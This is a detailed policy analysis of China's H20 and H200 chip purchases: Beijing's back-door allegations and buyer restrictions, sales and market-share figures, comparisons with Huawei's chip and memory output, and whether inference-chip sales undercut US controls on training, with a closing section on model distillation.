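In July 2024 the NDRC and other departments published a plan to raise the efficiency of Chinese data centres to internationally advanced levels by the end of 2030. A year later, Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) used the plan to argue against the H20. Yuyuantiantan is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Yuyuantiantan said the usual standard for an energy-saving server chip was 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt and the advanced standard was 1.0, while the H20 reached about 0.37.

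That figure matches the H20's specifications, since 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second divided by 400 watts is 0.37. The H100's ratio is about 1.4. When Nvidia designed the H20, it cut speed far more than power consumption.

The two governments' limits left Nvidia few options. To reach 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt at 400 watts, the H20 would have needed to perform 200 trillion operations per second. That would have given it a total processing performance of 3,200, well above the US notification threshold of 2,400. Alternatively, Nvidia could have kept the chip's speed and cut its power to 296 watts.

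Like the US thresholds, the Chinese standard leaves out memory bandwidth. The H20 has about 10 GB/s of bandwidth per watt of rated power, compared with about 4.8 for the H100, so it may well use less energy than the H100 when generating text for a few users at a time.

The standard does not seem to have stopped many purchases. Nvidia was still selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s in early 2025, well after the plan came out, and Yuyuantiantan did not say that the 0.5 level was binding on buyers.

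More direct pressure began in September 2024, when Bloomberg reported that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the H20. Nvidia's shares fell and those of its Chinese rivals soared (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). Chinese companies kept buying the chip in large numbers, so the guidance was either mild or easy to ignore.

### The back-door allegation

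The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and asked it to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting material. The regulator raised the possibility that a chip's location could be tracked and that the chip could be shut down remotely, according to Xinhua's summary of its statement, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

The CAC's evidence was weak. It said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology as mature. The first claim was true. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) noted that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to require location checks. Representative Bill Foster led a similar effort in the House. But neither claim shows that the H20 contained such a function. Congress would have had less reason to require location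 checks if Nvidia's chips had already been reporting their location to the US government.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain deliberate back doors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. The warning, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), did not name the H20.

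Yuyuantiantan offered a more technical case on 10 August, in three parts:

- Nvidia could build a circuit into the H20's power management that cuts the power once the chip has run for a set time or reached a set temperature or voltage.
- It could alter the firmware that starts the chip so that it checks the location or a licence and refuses to run if the check fails.
- It could deliver instructions through updates to the drivers that CUDA, its programming platform, depends on.

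Yuyuantiantan described what a manufacturer could do, but did not report that anyone had found such a circuit or instruction in an H20. Its simplest example, a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, also seems unlikely, because a data-centre chip running continuously passes 500 hours in three weeks and Chinese companies had been using H20s for more than a year. A longer timer or another trigger remains possible.

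The best evidence in the article comes from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that many of the functions needed to control chips remotely were already common in chips from Nvidia and others. A Chinese regulator could reasonably worry that a future US law would require Nvidia to switch them on. But that worry is about what the US might do later, and it applies to other Nvidia chips as much as to the H20.

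Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons and again in a longer August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that hackers could exploit any secret control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government introduced that encryption chip in 1993 with a way for officials to read encrypted traffic, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Yuyuantiantan instead concluded from the same episode that Washington had learned to install back doors quietly.

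On 22 August Huang said that China had asked about back doors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none, as 德正 (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the accusation, and nobody can prove from outside that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. But an accuser normally has to produce some evidence, and the CAC does not seem to have published a technical finding since making the accusation.

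The summons itself posed little legal risk. Geopolitechs says that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that the violations in question carry fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. The CAC opened one into Micron, the American memory maker, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them too. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but buyers knew what had happened to Micron.

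### Instructions to buyers

The Financial Times reported that the CAC acted without waiting for Nvidia's explanation. Within a week of Lutnick's 15 July remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", the regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders, according to Notebookcheck's summary of the report. MIIT then repeated the warning privately and the NDRC added its own, according to Fudzilla.

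Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* gives the same story and adds that the government had told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese makers. All three outlets were repeating the same newspaper's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites its own unnamed sources, who described notices sent to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, with the strongest warnings against using H20s for government or national security work. This sounds milder than a halt to orders. Officials may have told ByteDance and Alibaba more than they told other companies, or the sources may have described the same notices differently.

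Whatever their exact wording, the instructions did not force everyone to remove the H20s they already had. Ant Group, which handles a lot of financial data, was still tuning models for its H20s in 2026.

### The antitrust finding, the RTX Pro 6000D and customs

On 15 September 2025 China's market regulator, SAMR, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antitrust law. The case, opened in late 2024, concerned conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. It did not directly affect whether a company could buy an H20, but it gave the government another way to pressure Nvidia.

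Later that week, the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the chip, a workstation processor that buyers could also use for AI, to stay within the US limits. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which relied on people familiar with the decision.

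Early reports overstated the scope of the instruction. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction. The corrected report names only one chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The summer's guidance remained the relevant measure for the H20.

The Financial Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported in October that customs officers had begun inspecting shipments at major ports, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. If the report is right, the government had moved from advising companies against buying the chips to checking whether they complied.

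### What happened to sales

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025). Pressure from Beijing explains little of this, because Nvidia had no US licences to sell them there until August. Nvidia sold some of its H20 inventory outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of its earlier write-down.

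The next quarter is a better test, because Nvidia then had licences. H20 sales were about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. That was between 1% and 2.5% of the $2 billion to $5 billion that Nvidia had thought possible, and less than a thousandth of the $57.0 billion in total revenue that NVIDIA (2025) reported for the quarter. Nvidia reported about $60 million in sales under the August licences for the year, which leaves around $10 million for the following quarter.

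Kress said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China. Evidence from July suggests that politics mattered more than competition. At the end of that month Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, because Chinese demand was too strong to meet from stock. Huawei's chips cannot have improved enough in a few weeks to make that demand disappear. In late August The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to suspend work on the H20.

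Some of the shortfall may have had other causes. Nvidia and the US government had not settled the 15% payment, only a few customers had licences, and Chinese companies had stocked up before the April restriction. But the CAC had given buyers a reason to leave valid licences unused, which companies short of computing power would hardly have done without one.

### The H200 as a second case

Beijing also restricted purchases of the H200, which suits training as well as inference. Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy it in 2026, but they received few chips. Every purchase needed separate approval from the NDRC, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

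By July 2026 the Chinese government was preparing to relax its stance on Nvidia purchases. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number. Companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, so ten companies could in theory have bought a million.

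Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" (quoted in Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, a tenth of what the US licences allowed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed sources, adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, which made the permission much less useful.

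Even so, the two deliveries were significant, because 20,000 H200s have the computing speed of about 134,000 H20s, though the memory bandwidth of only 24,000. Nvidia must also have sold other H200s, because its $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would otherwise come to $120,000 per chip. The other chips may have gone to other companies or into the large stock of H200s in Hong Kong.

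### Why Beijing did it

If officials mainly feared a back door, they would probably have been strictest about sensitive work and the chips they found most suspicious. The warnings about government use fit this explanation. Yuyuantiantan also argued that the H20 was an especially good place to hide a shutdown function because Nvidia sold it almost only in China, so a shutdown wouldn't hurt customers elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the RTX Pro 6000D and could explain why officials were more willing to accept the H200, which Nvidia sells around the world.

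Other events fit the security explanation poorly. Regulators were discouraging purchases in September 2024, months before the bills on location checks, and the CAC reportedly told companies to stop ordering before it asked Nvidia for an explanation. The Hong Kong condition is also odd as a security measure, because a chip could be shut down remotely there as easily as on the mainland. Officials may have worried about the H20 in government systems, but that concern does not explain why they discouraged commercial buyers too.

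Lutnick's remarks may explain the timing in July. Senior Chinese officials found them "insulting", according to the Financial Times, and Tom's Hardware noted that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the drug on China. But anger at Lutnick cannot explain the guidance of 2024, and it would probably have faded long before the government restricted the H200 in 2026. A source close to the regulators told the Financial Times that the speech gave officials "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips, which suggests that they already had others. Lutnick had also told them what Washington hoped to gain from the sales, and officials who wanted China to depend less on American technology would have had good reason to act on that even if he had put it politely.

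A third possibility is that Beijing refused the H20 to get something better. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) observed that the CAC's summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* reported that the September measures fell around the talks in Madrid. These dates are weak evidence, since the two governments met so often that summer that almost any measure would have fallen near a meeting. The outcome is stronger evidence. In August 2025 Nvidia was discussing a stronger successor to the H20 with the US government, and by December Trump had offered the H200. China's Commerce Ministry had also denied ever asking for the H20, as a negotiator holding out for more might do.

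Beijing held up the H200 for more than half a year, although a government bargaining for better chips than the H20 would normally take them when they arrived. It could have been waiting for Blackwell chips, which Washington still refused to sell. That explanation is hard to rule out, because it would fit any refusal until the United States had offered every chip.

A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers best fits the record of Beijing's actions. It would explain why Beijing began pressing buyers in 2024, before any quarrel over security or manners. It would also explain the quotas for local chips, the involvement of economic planners, and the quick action against the RTX Pro 6000D, another modest chip that Chinese products might replace. Some commentators wanted such protection. One columnist, quoted by Asia Times, called the H20 "poisoned wine" because it would satisfy Chinese buyers while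 depriving domestic makers of the customers they needed to improve.

The wish to protect Chinese chipmakers also explains why the government let in some H200s but not many. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while remaining committed to self-sufficiency. Admitting a small number helps leading developers where Chinese chips are weakest and leaves most mainland orders to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Hong Kong condition does the same, but imperfectly. If Hong Kong had enough electricity to run H200s, mainland developers could send work there instead of buying Chinese chips.

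## How many H20s China bought, and whether Chinese chips could replace them

Chinese companies received roughly 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, and only about 5,000 under the licences it granted from August. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing speed of about 220,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million. Huawei can already replace the computing speed but has much more trouble replacing the bandwidth, because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

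### Production, orders and deliveries

Published H20 figures differ partly because some count production, some orders and some deliveries. The estimate of over a million for 2024, which Somala takes from SemiAnalysis, is for production. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a guide to how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales, cites a Reuters report on shipments. Analysts in that report put the 2024 total at about 1 million chips and the revenue at over $12 billion.

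The figure of $16 billion for early 2025 is for orders. IFP converted it into about 1.3 million chips, at roughly $12,000 each, but Nvidia delivered only some of them. Its H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April, together with the sales it lost then and expected to lose in the following quarter, add up to $15.1 billion, so the reported orders look genuine. On that reading, Nvidia had delivered less than a third of them when the restriction came, and around 900,000 chips never arrived. (Nvidia did not match its losses to particular orders, so the close fit may be partly luck.)

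Nvidia did not publish H20 revenue for 2024. You et al. estimate that the chip made up about 13% of Nvidia's sales of AI computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. They assume a price of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. The table uses these prices and applies the 2025 range to the last two quarters as well.

| Period | H20 sales to China | Approximate number of chips | Basis for the revenue |
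|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | about $13.3 billion | 0.9–1.3 million | Estimated share of Nvidia's sales |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 350,000–460,000 | Nvidia's accounts |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | none | none | Nvidia's accounts |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | 4,000–5,000 | Nvidia's accounts |
| Quarter to 25 January 2026 | about $10 million | about 1,000 | Annual figure less the previous quarter |

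China bought between 1.2 and 1.8 million H20s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 1,495,352, which is much more precise than the evidence justifies. That figure also relies on Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check on the range.

### One million H20s measured in H100s

| Measure | One million H20s | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 8-bit | 296 million trillion operations per second | 150,000 |
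| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 million TB/s | 1.2 million |
| Memory capacity | 96 million GB | 1.2 million |
| Output on a busy DeepSeek service | about 710 million tokens per second in decode | about 330,000 |

The same shipment looks eight times as large by bandwidth as by computing speed, because Nvidia cut the H20's speed but not its bandwidth.

The right measure depends on the work. For pre-training, a million H20s are worth about 150,000 H100s at best. For writing long answers to a few users at a time, they could be worth 1.2 million. For a large inference service, the best single figure is probably the 330,000 in the last row, though it comes from an imperfect comparison of measured results for Ant Group's H20s and LMSYS's H100s.

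### The H20's share of China's computing power

Most estimates of national computing power count H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed alone. By that measure, ChinaTalk puts the total available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its estimate has four parts:

- about 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad
- about 904,000 in Chinese-made chips
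- about 460,000 in foreign chips bought legally, including 224,000 in H20s
- about 452,000 in smuggled chips

The H20s therefore supply about 8% of the total, or 12% excluding the rented chips. ChinaTalk's second estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need, gives nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses a narrower count, which excludes smuggled and rented chips, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is roughly 1 million of the world's approximately 20 million H100-equivalents, and H20s make up about a fifth of the Chinese companies' total. According to a later estimate based on customs records and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China,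 including Chinese-made chips.

Epoch AI also found that, measured by rated speed, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Comparing them by bandwidth gives a very different result. The table uses ChinaTalk's chip counts.

| Chips in China | Number | Computing speed, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | 1.79 million |
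| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |

China's H20s have less than half the combined computing speed of its Huawei 910Cs but nearly three times the combined memory bandwidth. A policymaker who looked only at H100-equivalents, which measure computing speed, would conclude that Huawei had already supplied enough chips to replace the H20s.

### The case for selling

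Supporters argue that H20 sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, pay for American research and take customers from Huawei.

The software argument is about CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company with thousands of H20s has a good reason to keep writing for CUDA, and Epoch AI describes Huawei's alternative, CANN, as far less mature. This gives the United States lasting influence only if switching stays difficult and Chinese companies are free to choose their chips. The H20 probably creates less dependence than a training chip would, because moving a finished model to another chip usually takes less work than moving its training process.

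Huang made the argument about money in an interview with the Associated Press, quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), saying the United States should protect its security but also "compete and grow our technology industry and maximize our exports". H20 sales would pay for research only if they added to Nvidia's total revenue and Nvidia spent the extra money on research. They would not add to revenue if Nvidia could sell the same factory output elsewhere.

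The third argument, which Sacks made for the H20, is that selling American chips leaves less of the market to Huawei. IFP, which opposes the sales, describes a similar argument that selling China chips stronger than the H20 could slow its switch to domestic ones. Such sales would hurt Huawei immediately only if it had chips it could not sell. They could also hurt it more slowly by leaving it less money to expand, but only if money is what limits its output.

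### The reply

Opponents of H20 sales say Huawei sells everything it can make, so an extra H20 adds to China's supply without taking a sale from Huawei. IFP argued in April 2025 that Huawei might have parts for only about a million 910Cs, and that Chinese demand would far exceed what the company could produce.

IFP also argued that each H20 uses manufacturing capacity that Nvidia could use to make chips for American and allied buyers. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, and the H20 has one more stack of memory, so a million H20s use about as much factory capacity as a million H100s but give China only as much computing speed as 150,000 H100s.

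That trade-off applies only if Nvidia was short of capacity for parts that both chips use, and the prices suggest that not every H20 displaced an H100. Huang has said that Nvidia sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each, according to You and colleagues. If every H20 had displaced an H100, selling a million H20s would have reduced Nvidia's revenue by more than $10 billion. Nvidia is unlikely to have accepted that just to stay in the Chinese market. It may have made some H20s from dies with too many faults for an H100, since the H20 needs only 78 working processor blocks. Those chips would still have used memory and packaging capacity, so the trade-off would still partly apply.

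The argument that selling H20s to China leaves fewer chips for other buyers does not apply to the H20s that Nvidia had already built when the restriction came, since selling them in July 2025 would have taken almost nothing from buyers elsewhere. It applies better to the 300,000 new H20s that Nvidia reportedly ordered from TSMC that month.

### What limits Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely, especially for 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips for that year, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. You et al. suggest that the Commerce figure may count only chips made entirely in China. The best estimates below are from You et al. for 2024 and 2025 and from Epoch AI for 2026.

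| Year | Ascend chips, best estimate | Range of estimates | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 450,000 | 200,000–500,000 | 180,000 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 200,000–812,000 | 530,000 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 1–2 million | 880,000 |

The top of the range for 2025 is the market research firm IDC's count of shipments, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. It nearly matches McGuire's deliberately aggressive assumption, which was twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output he had found. McGuire therefore probably underestimated Huawei's production in his main scenario, but his conclusion did not depend on that estimate. He calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the figure below 4%.

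China is mainly short of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processor dies, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. China's memory makers are much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

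Huawei has responded by putting slower memory in about half its chips. The Ascend 950PR, which it began mass-producing in early 2026, has 128 GB of memory but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, two-fifths of the H20's. A second version, the 950DT, reaches 4 TB/s, the same as the H20, but needs HBM, which is scarce. Both do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, more than three times as many as the H20. The next table combines these specifications with Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026.

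| Chip | Number | Bandwidth per chip | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 1.4 million TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | up to 4.0 TB/s | up to 1.3 million TB/s |
| All Ascend chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | | up to 3.9 million TB/s |
| One million H20s | 1 million | 4.0 TB/s | 4.0 million TB/s |

Huawei's entire output for 2026 will have nearly six times the computing speed of the million H20s Nvidia delivered in 2024, but no more bandwidth. Huawei's total bandwidth will probably be lower than that, because Epoch AI expects most of the 950DTs to be a version with less memory, which may also be slower.

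Huawei advertises its Atlas 350 accelerator as having almost three times the performance of an H20. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that the accelerator uses the 950PR, a chip Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed for reading prompts. Huawei's claim is plausible for that job, but the H20 could be up to two and a half times as fast when generating an answer for a single user.

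A Chinese company might therefore want both chips, using 950PRs to process prompts and H20s to generate answers. This would require software to pass the KV cache between chips from rival makers. If companies solved that problem, selling more H20s could increase demand for some of Huawei's chips.

The evidence so far supports the opponents on Huawei's immediate sales. IDC's count of Huawei's shipments in 2025 is close to You and colleagues' estimate of its production, which is consistent with Huawei selling nearly everything it made. The supporters' argument about the longer term is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Steady orders from Huawei make that expansion easier to finance. But Beijing also wants those factories built and could pay for them itself, so selling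 China a few million H20s would probably not have stopped their construction.

### Nvidia's finances without the H20

Losing H20 sales has not visibly reduced Nvidia's research budget. Nvidia reported spending $13.4 billion on research and development in the half-year to July 2026, up 62% from a year earlier. Its reported revenue rose from $46.7 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when it sold no H20s in China, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

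In the same six months, Nvidia spent $39.8 billion buying back shares, about three times its research budget, so it was not short of money for research. Extra H20 revenue would mostly have gone to shareholders, and supporters would need to show that some of it paid for research Nvidia could not otherwise afford.

Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in August 2026, so the opponents' point about factory capacity remained relevant. Its revenue forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

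### Market share

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. IDC's figures show how far that has fallen.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million chips (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| Whole market | about 4 million | about 2 million |

Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market fell to 34% in 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% and Cambricon 5% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026).

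The trend is believable, but the numbers for Nvidia are hard to reconcile with its accounts. A 44% fall to 678,000 implies about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025 and about 1 million in the second. Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil in the quarter to October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). In the quarter to July 2026, its shipments of Hopper products to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. At the usual Hopper price, that is enough for perhaps 35,000 chips.

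IDC must be counting other products too, perhaps cheaper cards or chips that reached China through other countries. 凤凰网 notes that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included. IDC's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many H20s Chinese companies replaced, and they count units rather than computing speed or bandwidth.

### Models on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have begun to move away from Nvidia's software, mostly for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that companies in China now run strong open-weight models (models anyone can download) on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and that developers have started training some models on Chinese chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, mentioned Huawei's 950 series when answering investors' questions. Liang estimated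 that it takes about four Ascend chips to match one Nvidia Blackwell.

Chinese chips have displaced Nvidia's less in training than in inference. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market while Nvidia still led in training the best models. This weakens the argument that H20 sales keep developers dependent, because inference, the work the H20 does best, moved to Chinese chips first.

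Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, though. Ant Group was still adapting new models to its H20s in 2026, and the 1.5 million chips already in China will give their owners a reason to use CUDA for years. Selling more would have prolonged this dependence, but it would also have given Chinese companies more computing capacity.

### Shortages of computing power

If Chinese chips had fully replaced the H20, Chinese AI companies should have enough inference capacity. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. McGuire cites DeepSeek, which has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. But a developer can be short of computing power for training and still have enough to serve its users.

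Smuggling and renting are indirect signs of a shortage. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in about 140,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025, and suggests that the H20 restriction added to the incentive to smuggle. The estimate is uncertain, since news of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion raised the 2025 figure from 240,000. Smugglers prefer faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which are useful for training as well as inference. Smuggling therefore shows that Chinese companies want more computing power, but not that they lack a substitute for the H20.

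### What the H20 decisions changed

Several of these changes would probably have happened regardless of US policy on the H20. Huawei's growth in 2025 depended largely on parts it already had. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei used up much of its stockpile that year. The April restriction came too late to explain most of that supply.

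China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) names both Washington's limits on powerful chips and Beijing's promotion of local ones as causes of Nvidia's loss of market share. Beijing began pressuring buyers before the US restriction and continued after Nvidia had licences, so the shift to Huawei and to Chinese software is weak evidence of what the restriction achieved.

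The clearest effect of the US restriction is that Nvidia could not fill orders for roughly 900,000 H20s, at 2025 prices, between April and July 2025. Together, those chips would have had the computing speed of about 135,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of almost 1.1 million H100s. Most of them would probably have reached China without the April restriction, because Nvidia had expected to sell nearly all of them by 27 July, only days after Chinese regulators reportedly began telling large companies to halt new orders.

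## Whether selling inference chips defeats controls on training

The H20 helps Chinese developers somewhat in building better models and a great deal in running the models they already have. So whether selling it defeats the US controls on training depends on what the US government wants the controls to achieve. They could still delay China's best models while doing little to limit how widely China uses AI. Their effect on military and cyber uses is harder to judge because some of those uses need only a few chips.

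### What a control on training might be for

One possible aim of the controls is to make Chinese developers reach a given level of ability later than they would have with free access to H100s. Heim told ChinaTalk in August 2025 that the controls were still achieving this, because the H20 is not a great training chip.

A government might instead want to limit how widely a rival uses AI. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a note on the July 2025 reversal, argues that inference capacity was the more pressing bottleneck for China, since Beijing wants AI in practically every industry. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, similarly argues that the chips would let China serve more users and run more agents, even if they did not lead to better models. A control on training limits such use only indirectly, by leaving China with worse models to run.

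The third aim is to keep a lead in military and cyber uses, where the quality of the model and the number of copies can both matter, depending on the task.

Rhodium Group distinguishes two ways of setting the limit. The Biden administration followed a "freeze-in-place" policy, which held China at a fixed level while American chips improved. Under a "sliding scale", Washington would allow better chips as Huawei's improve. The sliding scale makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei, but it means no longer limiting the total amount of computing China has.

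### The argument that sales defeat the controls

The argument has four premises:

1. A company or an army can get a capable model without training one from scratch.
2. More computing at the time of use makes a model perform better.
3. AI agents can do AI research, and they run on inference chips.
4. The H20 is good at inference, and Nvidia can sell a great many of them.

If all four are true, a rule that withholds only training chips still lets buyers get much of the benefit of AI. The fourth is largely right, though the H20 loses its advantage over the H100 on services with heavy traffic. The other three need more qualification.

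### Getting a model without training it

The easiest way to get a model is to download an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

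This supports the first premise for an individual buyer, such as a Chinese factory or army unit, which can skip the training, but not for China as a whole. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. If the best free models are Chinese, somebody in China had to train them, and a control on training could still slow that work.

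The second route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

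Small collections of model answers can be useful too. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

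Imitation still involves training, but much less of it. Suppose a developer keeps all 16 million exchanges, each 5,000 tokens long, and trains a model that uses 37 billion weights per token. The standard formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 80 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

A thousand H20s at 40% utilisation could do that in three and a half days. Pre-training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large reportedly took about 200 times as much compute.

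Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for controls. The calculation suggests this is wrong for simple copying of answers. The argument is more plausible for reinforcement learning, where Anthropic says some of the companies used Claude to write tasks or grade attempts. The developer also needs a good base model, and AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

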